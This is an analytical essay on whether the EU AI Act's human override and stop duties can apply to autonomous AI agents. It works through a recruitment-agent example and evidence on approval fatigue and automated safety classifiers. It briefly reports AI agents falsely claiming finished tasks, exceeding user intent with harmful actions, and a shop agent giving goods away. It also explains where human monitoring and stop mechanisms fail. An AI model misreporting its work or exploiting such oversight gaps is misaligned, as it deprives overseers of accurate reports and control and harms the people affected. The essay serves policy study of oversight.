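# Do the EU AI Act's override and stop duties fit autonomous and agentic AI?

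## What the Act requires, and what is different about agents

The question is whether two duties in the EU AI Act still work when the system is an AI agent. Firms behind certain AI systems must make sure that a person can set aside or undo what the systems produce (the override duty) and can stop them (the stop duty). An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal, using outside tools such as email, calendars or databases, without a person approving each step. By the time anyone looks, an agent may have taken hundreds of steps, some of which may have affected other people.

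The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act entered into force in August 2024, before agents came into wide use. The override and stop duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, and many agents are not in that category. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs third-party assessment. The second is to have an intended use that appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task,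 but never for one that profiles people.

### The wording of Article 14

Both duties are in Article 14(4) of the Act, which the Commission's edition gives as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Article 14(1) requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Article 14(3) requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the form of oversight can differ between systems. The provider may build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the organisation using the system to put in place, or do both.

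Article 14(4) then lists five things that the person overseeing the system must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", a qualifier whose reach is itself in dispute:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
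- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools and methods are available;
- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or "otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output";
- (e) "intervene in the operation" of the system, or interrupt it by "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

Point (d) is the override duty and point (e) is the stop duty. In ordinary use, the three verbs in point (d) mean different things. To disregard an output is to give it no effect, to override it is to replace it with another decision, and to reverse it is to undo something that has already happened. Point (e) applies to the running system rather than to any single output. Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions, does not define "override", "reverse", "output" or "safe state", and much of the later argument depends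 on what those four terms mean.

The five abilities also depend on one another. Even if the stop button works well, an overseer who has not noticed a malfunction under point (a), or who accepts every score out of habit, has no reason to use the powers in points (d) and (e).

### Who owes what

Under Article 3, the provider is the person or organisation that builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A company that builds an agent for its own recruitment department is both provider and deployer. The overseer is the natural person the deployer assigns to carry out human oversight.

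Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a form that gives the overseer the abilities listed there. Under Article 26, deployers must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and the necessary support. They must also monitor the system's operation, suspend its use in certain cases, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. When an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system.

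Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organise their staff for human oversight. It does not specify how many overseers a system needs, what hours they must work or how often they must check it. This matters more for an agent than for a program that a clerk consults at a desk, because the clerk is present whenever the program produces something, while an agent can run overnight with nobody there. A provider can supply a stop button, but only the deployer can ensure that someone with the authority to press it is on duty while the agent runs.

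### Whether an agent is an AI system

The Act does not define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, regard the omission as deliberate, since the legislature chose to regulate AI systems by what they do and not by how engineers build them. They describe agents by five functional features: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks and decides their order, calls on outside software, carries out intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one, changes things outside itself (by sending an email or altering a database, for example), and adjusts its plan to the results. They consider the use of outside software the critical difference from a language model on its own.

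A system of this kind meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition covers a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which describes a program that picks its own next step. It says the system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that never changes can also qualify. For an explicit or implicit objective, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as an agent does when it reads a CV and works out a score. Those outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", as a sent email does.

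The European Commission reaches the same result in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the Act. It says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems, and that the agent will usually count as an AI system because it has some form of interface. The Commission writes "typically" because people use "agent" for different things, and it calls its thinking "only preliminary".

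The better reading of the Act's definition is that agents are AI systems, but not everyone accepts that the fit is complete. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position and had warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The text gives this concern some support, because the definition's examples of outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, but not actions. However, the words "such as" make the list open, and it would be odd to exclude a system because it influences its environment directly. It is less clear that each action of an agent is an "output" in the sense of the override duty, which uses the same word.

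The 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds the phrase "Agentic AI" to an annex. The annex lists the codes that conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that check certain systems before sale, use to state which technologies they are competent to examine. It includes agentic AI among the emerging technologies that no other code covers. The amendment does not define agentic AI or attach any oversight rule to it.

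### Speed, learning and chains of action

Discussions of agents and Article 14 often treat machine speed, learning after release, and multi-step action through tools as one issue. These features often occur separately, and each makes the duties harder to apply in a different way.

A system has machine speed when it acts faster than a person can follow. A trading algorithm can send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, yet it may follow fixed rules and do only one kind of task. Its overseer may understand every order and still have no time to override one before it takes effect.

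Learning after release means that the system's behaviour changes once it is in use. The system may keep updating its parameters from new data, or it may store memories that alter what it does later. Nannini and colleagues count such memory, and a model's adjustment to the material it is given, as adaptiveness under the Act. A program that reads X-ray images and retrains itself on each hospital's scans has this feature, even if a radiologist can check each result without time pressure. Such learning makes point (a) harder to meet, because what the overseer was taught about the system's limits may be wrong a few months later.

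Even an agent whose model never changes, and which works no faster than a clerk, can act in many steps through tools. Each step builds on the result of the previous one, and some steps have effects outside the system that the overseer cannot undo from the control panel. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2025 test in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, setting prices and managing the stock. Over a month the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Nobody would consider a vending machine a high-risk system, but the example matters because the trouble lay in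 the whole run of decisions. Many of them were harmless enough on their own, and no single output was the obvious one to override.

The remedies also differ. Slowing a system down gives the overseer time but does not address a model that has drifted since its assessment. Freezing the model stops the drift, but the agent can still send two thousand emails. The codes in the 2026 amendment partly reflect this distinction, since systems that learn from their environment have a separate code from the one that includes agentic AI.

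### A recruitment agent

An invented example makes the duties easier to test. A software firm (the provider) sells a recruitment agent to an employer (the deployer), and a recruiter on the employer's staff is the overseer. The employer uses the agent to process 2,000 applications for a group of vacancies overnight, in eight hours. For each application, the agent takes about six actions: it opens the file, compares the CV with the job requirements, scores the application, records the score in the applicant database, sends a rejection or books an interview, and updates the candidate's status.

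The agent is a high-risk system because Annex III, point 4(a), covers systems intended for recruitment, in particular "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. Nannini and colleagues put an almost identical agent in the same category, except that theirs drafts the rejection emails, while this one sends them. The exemption for minor tasks does not apply, because scoring candidates on their suitability for a job is profiling.

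Rearranging the work would not help the provider either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose determines its class, and a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. The draft also treats linked components as a single system where they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, and expressly mentions agentic systems. Splitting the agent into a scoring module and a mailing module would therefore not take the combined selection process outside the rules. The guidelines are still a consultation draft, but on this point they follow closely from the Act's reliance on intended purpose.

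Two thousand applications at six actions each make 12,000 actions in an eight-hour night, or one every 2.4 seconds, so the agent spends 14.4 seconds on each application. Under per-decision oversight, a person reviews each output or action and can change it. Even at one minute per application, which is a short time to review a CV, this would take a little over 33 hours, so the employer would need five recruiters working through the night to keep pace.

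The recruiter can still exercise some of the five abilities without much difficulty. They can learn beforehand what the scores mean and which kinds of CV the agent handles badly, and an alert can go out if the rejection rate jumps. They can also decide not to use the agent for a particular vacancy, which is one of the choices in point (d). The other choices in point (d) are harder to exercise. In the morning, the recruiter may find a score they would have disregarded, but the rejection based on it reached the candidate at three o'clock. If someone presses stop halfway through the night, some candidates will have an interview, others will have a rejection, and a thousand will have heard nothing. The Act does not specify whether that is a safe state.

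The example shows the strain from multi-step action most clearly. Speed adds some strain too, though 2.4 seconds is a long time by the standards of trading algorithms, and a person could follow any single action. The agent as described does not learn, but it would if the provider let it adjust its scoring based on which candidates the employer later hired.

### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, including the recruitment agent, and from 2 August 2028 to those classed as high-risk under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in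 October 2026, confirms both dates.

A main reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, technical documents that providers can follow to be presumed compliant. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, including the one on human oversight. Providers of agents therefore have the text of Article 14 but no agreed technical account yet of what satisfies it.

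The amendment also limits which systems the duties cover. A system already on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment agent launched in November 2027 without Article 14 applying to it, as long as the provider does not significantly change its design. Article 14 will not apply directly to AI in machinery, such as industrial robots. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to take effect by 2 August 2028.

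### Where the disagreement lies

Some argue that the duties attach to the system and not to each decision, so it is enough for a person to watch the operation as a whole and intervene through limits, alerts, suspension or shutdown. The recruiter would then not need to read 2,000 CVs. Others argue that agents cannot meet the duties as they stand. Gardhouse and colleagues come close to this position, finding the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. Advocates of anticipatory oversight want a person to set the agent's rules, limits and hand-over conditions before it acts, and to revise them after inspecting what it did. These groups disagree about whether a person can intervene in time at machine speed, whether "reverse the output" covers an email already sent or a payment already made, and where in a chain of tools and services a halt must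 take effect. They also disagree about what happens to the duties when a system keeps learning or resists being stopped, and how far the duties apply to general-purpose models and the many agents that are not high-risk.

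## The view that the duties attach to the system, not to each decision

On the system-level view, the recruiter does not have to read 2,000 CVs in a night, because Article 14 requires a system that a person can watch, correct and stop, but does not specify how often the person must do so. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties for failed oversight, describes the law as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. EU financial law already takes a similar approach to trading algorithms, through limits and a power to cancel all orders at once.

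Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make the fullest case for this view. They sort human roles by what happens if the person does nothing. If a decision cannot take effect until someone approves it, that person is part of the process. If it takes effect by default but someone can block or change it, that person stands outside the process. Baum and Laux place overseers in the second group. Their overseer is prepared for the task, monitors the system consciously and can intervene to reduce risk substantially. Someone can fit that description without taking part in every decision, while a clerk who must approve each one but does so without thinking does not.

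In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight similarly, as monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Neither definition settles whether the Act permits system-level oversight, which depends on the Act's wording. Baum and Laux say expressly that they are not interpreting the Act's terms.

### "Enabled", "commensurate" and "proportionate"

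Article 14(4) requires only that overseers "are enabled" to do the five things on its list, not that they do them for each decision. A train company that fits an emergency brake in every carriage has enabled passengers to stop the train, even if nobody ever pulls it. Article 26 does not require deployers to approve each output either.

Article 14(3) also supports the view, because a duty of "commensurate" oversight would leave little to adjust if a person had to review every output of every high-risk system. But the word can also make the duty stricter. On an ordinary reading, more autonomy calls for more oversight, and an agent that rejects job applicants by itself is both highly autonomous and a serious risk to the people it rejects. A provider can use Article 14(3) to choose a form of oversight that suits an agent, but it would be perverse to use it to argue that an agent too autonomous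 for close supervision needs hardly any oversight.

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) allow at least two readings. The broad reading lets a provider leave out an ability altogether if supplying it would be disproportionate. The narrow reading requires that the overseer have all five abilities and lets only their form and strength vary. The narrow reading seems better, because people could hardly oversee a system effectively, as Article 14(1) requires, if nobody could override or stop it. The system-level view is compatible with the narrow reading, because it only needs the qualifier to govern when and how often a person steps in.

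Nannini and colleagues, whose reading of Article 14 is otherwise among the stricter ones, also take the qualifier to mean that human intervention before a decision is not always required, and that the need for it depends on the risk that remains after the provider's other measures.

### The check by two people

Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". The drafters explicitly required a human check on every result for only this kind of system. Supporters of the system-level view infer that the drafters did not impose that requirement on other systems.

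The inference is strengthened by an exception in the same paragraph, which allows EU or national law to lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. It would be odd for the legislator to consider a check on each result too heavy for some police uses of face recognition, yet impose one, without saying so, on every program that sorts CVs.

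The argument has a weakness, because the two-person check in Article 14(5) applies "in addition" to the ordinary measures. A defender of per-decision oversight can reply that review by one person is the ordinary measure and that Article 14(5) merely adds a second reviewer. The contrast would then show only that an employer does not need two recruiters for each CV. However, the one-person review would have to come from paragraphs 3 and 4, and neither contains anything like the ban in paragraph 5 on acting before someone has confirmed the result. Nannini and colleagues also treat prior human intervention as an absolute obligation only for biometric identification.

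### "In any particular situation"

The strongest textual support for the view that the duties attach to each decision is the phrase "in any particular situation" in the override duty, Article 14(4)(d). In recruitment, a "situation" is most naturally read as one candidate's application. A recruiter who learns of a rejection only after the candidate has read it had no chance to override it in that situation, whatever power the recruiter had over the system as a whole.

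The reply depends on the word "any". An overseer who may override any output does not have to consider overriding each one, just as a judge who may adjourn any hearing does not have to consider adjourning each one. This answers the claim that a person must review everything, but not the narrower claim that the overseer must be able to override every output. The judge can adjourn any hearing because they are in the room. A recruiter at home with a stop button on their phone can halt the agent, as point (e) requires, but cannot override the rejection of a particular candidate, which point (d) covers.

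Practitioners have raised the same point on Futurium, the European Commission's online discussion forum. In a June 2026 exchange under Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Royce Priem argued that points (d) and (e) assume a period in which intervention is still possible. For Priem, the real difficulty is proving that the person acted within that period, which a log entry recording an override does not do.

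The rest of Article 14 fits this middle position better than it fits either extreme:

- Point (a) refers to monitoring the system's operation and detecting anomalies, which is how one would describe supervising a running process.
- Point (b) mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that inform or advise human decision-makers, so the drafters evidently expected some high-risk systems to do more than advise. Compulsory review of each output would turn all of those into advisory tools.
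- The aim in Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks, and someone who only inspects results afterwards prevents nothing for the people already affected.

So the better reading is that nobody has to review every decision, but the provider must give the overseer a real opportunity to override individual decisions before they do harm. No court has confirmed this. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that separate guidance on the high-risk requirements will follow, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

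For the recruitment agent, the middle reading is less demanding than it may sound. Baum and Laux point out that how much time passes does not matter, as long as a person can intervene before a decision takes effect. The agent could score all 2,000 applications overnight and hold the rejections until late morning. Before then, the recruiter could sort the list, open any file that looked wrong and withdraw a rejection, without reading the rest.

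The employer may still need a person in each decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", subject to exceptions. Baum and Laux accept that this wording naturally calls for a human gate on each decision. They also cite *SCHUFA*, in which the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. System-level oversight of an agent could therefore satisfy Article 14 while the agent's use still breaches the GDPR. Even if Baum and Laux are right that a well-prepared overseer may protect people better than someone who approves everything by rote, Article 22's requirements would be the same.

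### Levels of oversight in guidance and draft standards

In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), divides the general oversight duty into three levels. "Human in command" applies to every system and means that a person is ultimately responsible and makes the critical decisions. The deployer then chooses between "human in the loop", where a person intervenes in every action, and "human on the loop", where the system acts by itself and a person checks afterwards and can reverse what it did.

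AESIA leans towards per-decision oversight. For high-risk uses it usually recommends a person in the loop, even when there are many actions, and it does not particularly recommend checking afterwards because damage to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. In its two worked examples, a doctor validates each dose from an insulin pump, and an official validates each payment from a system that processes families' applications for public aid. Yet AESIA concedes that the volume of actions often makes it impossible to intervene in every one, and it does not explain what a deployer should do when a high-risk agent takes too many actions to supervise in this way.

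AESIA says that at either level of autonomy the system must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, separate from any plan for restoring the business process afterwards. The system must also record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took, so that overrides can be traced. The provider builds the mechanisms for each level, and the deployer decides which level to use. AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode for testing and training, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to check whether overseers notice.

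The guide counts against the system-level view only to a limited extent. AESIA recommends per-action review but does not claim that the Act requires it. Its scheme also has no clear place for a person who watches a system live and can step in before an action takes effect, because AESIA uses "on the loop" to mean checking afterwards, while Baum and Laux also use it for live monitoring. AESIA's worry about harm that is hard to reverse applies much less to an agent that holds its rejections until the recruiter has had a chance to look at them.

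The guide refers providers to a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, which was then meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. But the version that the European standards bodies sent out for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), lists a separate Part 3 as a new project approved on 11 March, which at that stage covered both transparency and oversight.

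prEN 18229-3 is therefore the document to watch, as it deals only with human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. It is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

The structure of Part 3 is closer to the system-level view than the Spanish guide is. DIN lists retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring as the three categories of measure. The clauses on risk management cover the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state each have their own clause. The only heading about technically preventing unreviewed outputs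 is in the part on remote biometric identification, which matches the argument from Article 14(5). But this is a draft, and providers will gain a presumption of compliance only if the EU's *Official Journal* publishes a reference to the finished standard.

Some proposals for compliant recruitment still leave the hiring decision to a person. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, developed a compliance toolkit with a partner bank. In their model process, software extracts information from CVs, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and human resources staff make the final decision, for reasons of accountability and compliance. But the recruiters review the shortlist, so they may never see an applicant whom the software ranks too low. Most rejections can therefore happen without a human decision, even when a person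 decides every hire.

### What review of every action would take

Per-decision oversight takes far more staff time if each action counts as a decision. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the recruitment agent's 12,000 actions would take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours, and the employer would need 13 people on an eight-hour night shift to keep up. Much of that time would go on steps that rarely need judgment, such as opening a file or updating a status field. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each action as "impossible by construction" when an agent plans and acts across a long task. That is too strong for an agent that can wait for an answer, but waiting removes most of the reason for using an agent.

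Even an employer willing to pay for the 100 hours might get little protection from them. The best recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of these requests that users accept at 93%. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97% by August 2026.

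A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. At the recruitment agent's pace, a reviewer would receive 50 requests in two minutes.

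Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, and both missed 110.

The testers in the experiment were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Those who had reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The result may not carry over to recruitment, because an unfair score looks like any other score and is harder to spot than a command that deletes a database. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was explaining why the classifier would replace most permission requests by default.

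Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. The groups were not randomly assigned, and a model graded the harm.

Clinicians appear to have the same problem as programmers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

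People seem to engage more when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval and 3% of individual permission requests. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a user may reject a safe plan after deciding they want something else. Still, they are a reason to focus an overseer's attention on a few large choices.

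The evidence weakens the case for requiring approval of every action, since an approval step can be formally in place and still stop very little. This doesn't mean a classifier can replace the overseer, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, however well the software performs.

### Approval according to risk

Nannini and colleagues want software to assign each proposed action a level of oversight before the agent carries it out, rather than have people review every action or monitor only the system as a whole. The levels range from later audit, through live monitoring, to advance approval, and depend on the type of action and the circumstances at the time. For example, they say a credit score close to the lending threshold needs more oversight because an error is more likely to change the outcome. They consider later review insufficient for irreversible actions, such as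 emailing an outsider, whenever the remaining risk would be unacceptable.

They also propose that the system record who was notified about an action, what that person decided and why. Without such records, they argue, a provider can show that it designed oversight but not that anybody exercised it. They acknowledge that no existing infrastructure meets this standard.

It also goes further than the Act's text. Article 14(3) ties oversight to the risks of the AI system, and the provider must identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market. This allows rules that treat risky actions differently from routine ones, but it does not clearly require a new calculation for each action. The argument about evidence is more persuasive, because an employer with only monthly averages will struggle to show a regulator how its recruiter oversaw the agent.

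Sirkkavaara makes a similar argument in *Article 14 at runtime*, a Futurium post that drew replies in April and May 2026. The post imagines an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each step may look harmless, but in sequence they are a classic way to steal data, and no assessment of the model before release would catch it. Sirkkavaara therefore argues that every consequential action should get a recorded decision to allow it, refuse it or send it to a person. The decision should also reflect how uncertain the risk estimate is. A score of 0.4 calls for more caution if the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is between 0.35 and 0.45. Sirkkavaara promotes an open-source tool that does this kind of work, and so has an interest in the argument.

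Remy Wehrung objected that regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Wehrung thought the more important question was why anyone had given the agent all three permissions, which is a question for those who favour rules fixed before the agent acts. Sirkkavaara replied that banks do score every transaction automatically and pass a small fraction to staff, and that agents need the same.

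That reply brings the two sides close to agreement. Software can check and record every action, while a person approves only the risky ones and monitors the overall figures. Baum and Laux favour this kind of layered oversight when the person running a process is also its only plausible overseer. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives a medical example, in which one person monitors a system's overall technical performance while doctors assess the individual outputs that need their expertise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that a person approve actions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, with lighter supervision elsewhere.

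The recruitment agent could work in the same way. It would open files, score applications and update records without approval, but hold any application that scored close to the cut-off. If it held 5% of them, the recruiter would have 100 applications to read. At five minutes each, this would take a little over eight hours instead of 100. The other 1,900 would not have to wait, because the software would suspend only the steps that depend on a held action, as Nannini and colleagues propose.

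Claude Code's automatic mode already applies part of this design. It allows file reads and edits within the project without further checks, and sends riskier actions to the classifier. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If no user is available, the process ends, as could happen with an agent that runs overnight.

In Anthropic's tests, the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. At that rate, it would needlessly interrupt the recruitment agent 48 times overnight. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That sample is small, but the misses are the more serious problem, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

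Selective approval depends on the filter that decides which cases a person sees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that monitoring needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one, and in recruitment a bad action may not be unusual. Suppose the agent marks down everyone with a career break. It may reject these applicants with high confidence, far from the cut-off, and each rejection will look ordinary. A recruiter who reads only the borderline cases would miss the problem, and even one who read every file might not see the pattern. To catch it before the rejections go out, the recruiter would also have to read a random sample of the high-confidence rejections and compare rejection rates between groups of applicants.

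## The view that agents cannot meet the duties

Random samples and comparisons between groups help the recruiter only if they reveal the agent's errors before the rejections go out. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can count on catching an agent's mistakes in time. They argue that Article 14(4) rests on the naive assumption that a person can follow the system's relevant behaviour in real time, halt the system and reverse what it did. They write that such control is "difficult to establish for AI agents in practice" and that the usual emergency tools "might not be effective", but they do not claim that agents can never meet the duties.

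### Legibility, triggers and safe states

The argument starts with how little a person can see of an agent's work. Agents can work faster and on a larger scale than people, they may hand tasks to other agents, and nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions. The recruiter's log may show that the agent opened a file, gave a score of 41 and sent a rejection, but not why it gave that score. The log may also be inaccurate. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not, so a provider has to check the database itself as well as the agent's account of it.

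Gardhouse and colleagues describe kill switches as shutting a system down when certain events occur, so somebody must foresee and specify those events. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may fail in a way that nobody listed. A similar worry applies to testing. Nannini and colleagues calculate that an agent that can use k tools over n steps has up to kⁿ possible paths. If the recruitment agent could choose among six tools at each of six steps, it would have 46,656 paths. With ten tools it would have a million.

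Rollback (returning a system to an earlier condition) requires a safe state to return to. Gardhouse and colleagues think there may be no such state once an agent has taken irreversible actions. They add that even workable oversight can cost so much that there is no longer a reason to buy an agent.

The point about triggers is the weakest of these as an objection to Article 14. The stop duty calls for a button or similar procedure that a person can use, and a person does not need a list of events to use it. A recruiter who finds that the agent has rejected every applicant over fifty can press stop even if nobody foresaw that failure. Automatic triggers can also be broad, such as a rejection rate well above normal, whatever the cause. Some limits work whichever of the 46,656 paths the agent takes, such as email software that holds all rejections until late morning.

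The Act links the safe state to halting the system, not to rolling back its actions. A provider that cannot recall a sent email may have a problem with the override duty, but that does not mean it has failed to supply a stop.

The argument therefore depends mostly on legibility, since a person can only respond to what they notice. The Act requires less legibility than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest. The overseer must be able to "duly monitor" the system's operation and understand its "relevant capacities and limitations", but neither phrase requires an explanation of every score. An agent with opaque reasoning can satisfy point (a) if its failures show up early enough in something a person can read. An agent that marks down applicants for career breaks may well not satisfy it unless someone thinks to compare those applicants with the rest.

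### What deployers must do

A well-designed control has no effect if the deployer never uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must design oversight measures and explain them to deployers, but that deployers do not have to use them. On their reading, Article 26 requires deployers to appoint a competent overseer, observe the system passively, and suspend its use when a risk appears. Even the monitoring depends on the provider's instructions. They find this strange because deployers are closest to what the system does in the world.

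*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds a related mismatch. Automation bias arises in the deployer's workplace, yet Article 14 requires only the provider to make overseers aware of it. Legislators discussed moving a significant part of oversight to deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect this. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the legal newsletter *In Principle*, likewise finds the Act clear about its aims but much less clear about the specific duties of those who use AI systems.

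However, the claim that deployers need not implement the measures goes too far. Under Article 13(3)(d), the instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, and deployers must follow those instructions. If the instructions require a recruiter to check and release the rejections each morning, an employer that switches off the hold is in breach. Article 26(3) also presupposes that deployers implement the provider's measures, since it leaves them free to organise their own staff when doing so.

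The better criticism is that the deployer's duty depends on how demanding the provider's instructions are. An employer told only to "monitor as appropriate" is required to do very little. Vague instructions would count against the provider's compliance, but that does not help the applicants the agent rejects in the meantime.

The duty to suspend also lacks detail. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of powers to halt running systems, notes that Article 26(5) applies when a deployer has "reason to consider" that there is a risk. But the Act does not specify who may order the suspension, what evidence they need, or when the system may restart. A recruiter who sees an agent behaving oddly at two in the morning may not know whether to pause it or wait for the head of department.

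The same study offers some evidence that this matters. It used AI models from rival laboratories to code some 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. The study then looked at cases where a stop was possible but did not happen. For systems with informational, economic or social effects, such as biased risk scoring, people mostly had some practical means of intervening, but nobody had clear authority to use it. For vehicles, robots and other systems that acted physically or autonomously, the means of stopping was mostly missing.

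A recruitment agent has features of both groups because it makes social and economic decisions and also acts by itself. If it is more like the scoring systems, its main problem is unclear authority, which better rules for deployers could fix. The 80% figure probably makes stops look rarer than they are, because a system that someone stops before it does harm is less likely to reach the database. In the study, stops also became more likely as autonomy increased. This is some evidence against the view that autonomy prevents control, although people may intervene more often because autonomous systems alarm them.

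### Change the rules or keep the agent off the market

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act applies to agents but fits them badly, and that policymakers must change course soon. They do not propose new wording for Article 14(4). In their view, more detailed rules alone cannot solve the problem of monitoring agents, and regulators also need technical expertise and staff. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had 125 employees in late 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the voluntary Code of Practice for providers of such models wanted 200 people working on the Act.

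Nannini and colleagues start from much the same difficulties but reach the opposite conclusion, that the law already deals with such agents by keeping them off the market. Product safety law usually works this way. If a manufacturer cannot make a lift with a working brake, it cannot sell the lift, and the rule on brakes stays in place.

Their claim covers only high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. The provider cannot show that such an agent remains within the limits it was assessed for, or tell when the agent leaves them. The provider therefore fails the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale, as well as Article 14 on human oversight.

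Nannini and colleagues were wrong in April 2026 to call the requirements "already binding" and to present the bar on sale as current law. Legislators had adopted the requirements, but these did not yet apply. Since the postponement, Article 14 cannot keep a recruitment agent off the market before December 2027.

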